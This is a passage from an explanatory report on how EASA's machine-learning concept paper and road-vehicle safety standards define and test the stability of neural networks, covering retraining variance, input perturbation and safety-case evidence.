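Regulators also ask for stability, but they often mean something other than agreement between retrained networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the meanings in a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 2 of the paper, from March 2024, previews future rules and is not legally binding. It sets objectives for applicants, the companies seeking approval for a system, and for most objectives it describes "anticipated means of compliance", the evidence EASA expects to accept.

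| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What changes between the cases compared |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that training is reproducible | Samples of the data, in some of the suggested methods |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm | The training data and, optionally, the random initial weights |
| LM-12 | Verification that the trained model is stable | The input, for example through sensor noise |
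| IMP-09 | The same for the model in its final, executable form | The input, for example through sensor noise |
| IMP-06, IMP-07 | An assessment of the effects of conversion and of a different platform | Software and hardware |

None of these objectives specifies how many training runs to do. The first two concern retraining variance, and the other four concern a network that already exists.

The definition of a stable trained model is mathematical. If $f$ is the network, $x$ an input and $x'$ a slightly disturbed version of it, then

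$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

A change in the input smaller than $\delta$ must change the output by less than $\varepsilon$. The applicant chooses these limits. The disturbances should represent the conditions the system is designed for, and the tests should cover that whole range, including ordinary and extreme cases.

A network can meet this definition and still make unstable decisions. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and a pedestrian's confidence score is 0.43. Noise may lower the score to 0.39, a change that is within the limit but puts the score below a threshold of 0.4. A developer who wants stable decisions has to test the decision itself or require a larger margin above the threshold. A network that is consistently wrong can also meet the definition.

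The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability similarly, as the ability to produce the same output under specified disturbances of the input. A supplier can truthfully call a network stable under either definition after training it only once.

### What counts as evidence of stable training

For reproducible training, EASA suggests estimating the bias and variance of the chosen family of models. Bias means systematic error from a model that is too simple, and variance means sensitivity to small changes in the training data. EASA suggests k-fold sampling as one method. With five folds, the applicant divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part each time. This requires repeated training, but it is designed to vary the data, and any change of seed is incidental. EASA also suggests using held-out data, which an applicant could do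 with a single network. Since the agency offers these methods only as examples, the objective does not clearly require retraining.

EASA links reproducibility to low variance. An applicant could fix the seed and use deterministic software to produce the same network twice, but this would not show that variance is low. Training would be reproducible only in the narrow sense, but the fixed setup would help with a separate configuration management objective (CM-01), under which applicants keep the data and tools under version control.

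A related objective, LM-08, asks applicants to check that variance stays within their own limits. The suggested measure is the statistical variance of the "in sample error", the error on the training data. Read literally, this would miss the problem. If a single network gets a share $e$ of the training examples wrong, the variance of its errors over those examples is

$$e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 1%, the result is 0.0099 whether retrained networks all fail on the same examples (case A earlier) or on different ones (case B). An applicant can avoid this by calculating the variance between retrained networks instead, but only churn would distinguish the two cases.

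Of EASA's objectives, LM-11, which covers the learning algorithm, comes closest to addressing retraining variance. EASA defines a stable learning algorithm as one whose resulting model does not "change a lot" when the training data changes slightly. The changes it suggests are replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. It adds that random initial weights, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings "may also be considered".

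In practice, an applicant can hardly assess the effect of a training change without also measuring the effect of the random seed. Summers and Dinneen found that almost any change at the start of training causes the same instability. Suppose an applicant replaces 1% of the training images, retrains, and finds that the old and new networks disagree on 10.9% of test images. If two networks trained on identical data with different seeds disagree on 10.7%, the replaced images contributed almost nothing to the disagreement. Without that second comparison, the applicant could wrongly attribute the disagreement to the replaced images.

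The result also depends on how the applicant measures change. Under another objective, LM-02, applicants define their own stability metrics and acceptable levels. Those same networks had almost equal accuracies, so an applicant who chose average accuracy could report success, while one who chose churn would be concerned.

Theory might in principle make some of this retraining unnecessary. Under objective LM-04, EASA asks for a limit on the generalisation gap $G$, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error in use. One such limit is

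$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how complicated a pattern the family of networks can fit, and $\delta$ is here the accepted probability that the limit fails. The limit applies to whatever network training produces, regardless of the seed, so a tight one would cap how badly a retrained network could perform on average. But with a $d$ of one million and 100 million training examples, it still allows a gap of 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

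Mathematical proof is more realistic for a trained model. In a joint project published in April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods, which prove properties of software, to a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They obtained concrete evidence about the network's stability but concluded that the tools needed further development to handle models with many inputs. A camera image gives a model far more inputs than bearing measurements do. The applicant would also have to repeat the proof after every retraining.

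### Hardware, bought models and excluded uses

Compiling a network or running it on a different processor can also change its results, and EASA covers this in more detail than the random seed. Applicants should set tolerances for the difference between the trained network's outputs and those of the version that will run on the aircraft. They should also assess the effects of different mathematical libraries, unless they carry out complete verification on the final hardware. The implementation requirements also include the worst-case execution time. EASA says existing hardware guidance is insufficient for graphics processors, partly because of their "non-deterministic pipelining".

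A company that buys a finished network can rely on the supplier's documentation for the analysis of the learning algorithm, if the documentation is good enough. Otherwise, the company must meet the objective of analyzing the algorithm itself. A company that fine-tunes an existing network must meet all the learning objectives itself, even if someone else tested the original network.

EASA will initially accept machine learning only below the highest assurance levels, which excludes the most critical functions, and it does not accept systems that continue to learn in operation. It also notes that judging the significance of a change to an approved design may require new criteria. The average score alone would be a poor criterion for a retrained network.

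### Rules still in preparation

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. Its first proposal would create specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published the proposal in November 2025 and the comment period ended in March 2026. As of 10 September 2026, the agency had not responded to the comments. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

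EASA (2026) has also proposed an Issue 3 of the concept paper, which was open for comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning. Evidence on repeated training would be particularly valuable there, because a few failed runs can account for most of the spread. It also adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent, so there may be nobody on board to notice that a detection keeps disappearing.

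EASA initiated a research project called MLEAP, which studied ways to verify the stability of both learning algorithms and trained models and delivered its final report in May 2024. When Issue 2 appeared, a joint group of the standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE was still writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. EASA planned to use the project and the standard to add practical detail and to help decide what evidence to accept.

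### Road vehicles

The US braking standard, FMVSS No. 127, requires tests of the whole car but doesn't specify how the manufacturer trains its networks. Other standards more directly address why a perception system might fail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

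A safety case leaves much of the choice of evidence to the developer, so the wording of a claim largely determines which runs the developer has to repeat. For a claim that the released network detects wheelchair users up to 40 metres away, the relevant evidence is repeated trials of that network. If the developer also claims that monthly retraining will not lose those detections, it needs results from several trained networks, or a test that every new network must pass before release.

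Such a rule might require the new network to detect every one of 400 listed hazardous cases that the old one detected. This directly checks the network that will go into the vehicle, and it works however unstable the training is. But suppose each retraining has a 0.5% chance of losing any given case, independently of the others. Only 13% of new networks would then pass, and the developer would have to train seven or eight on average to get one that does. Halving the chance of a lost detection would raise the share that pass to 37%. A network might also pass partly by luck, so the developer should confirm the result on similar cases that played no part in the selection.
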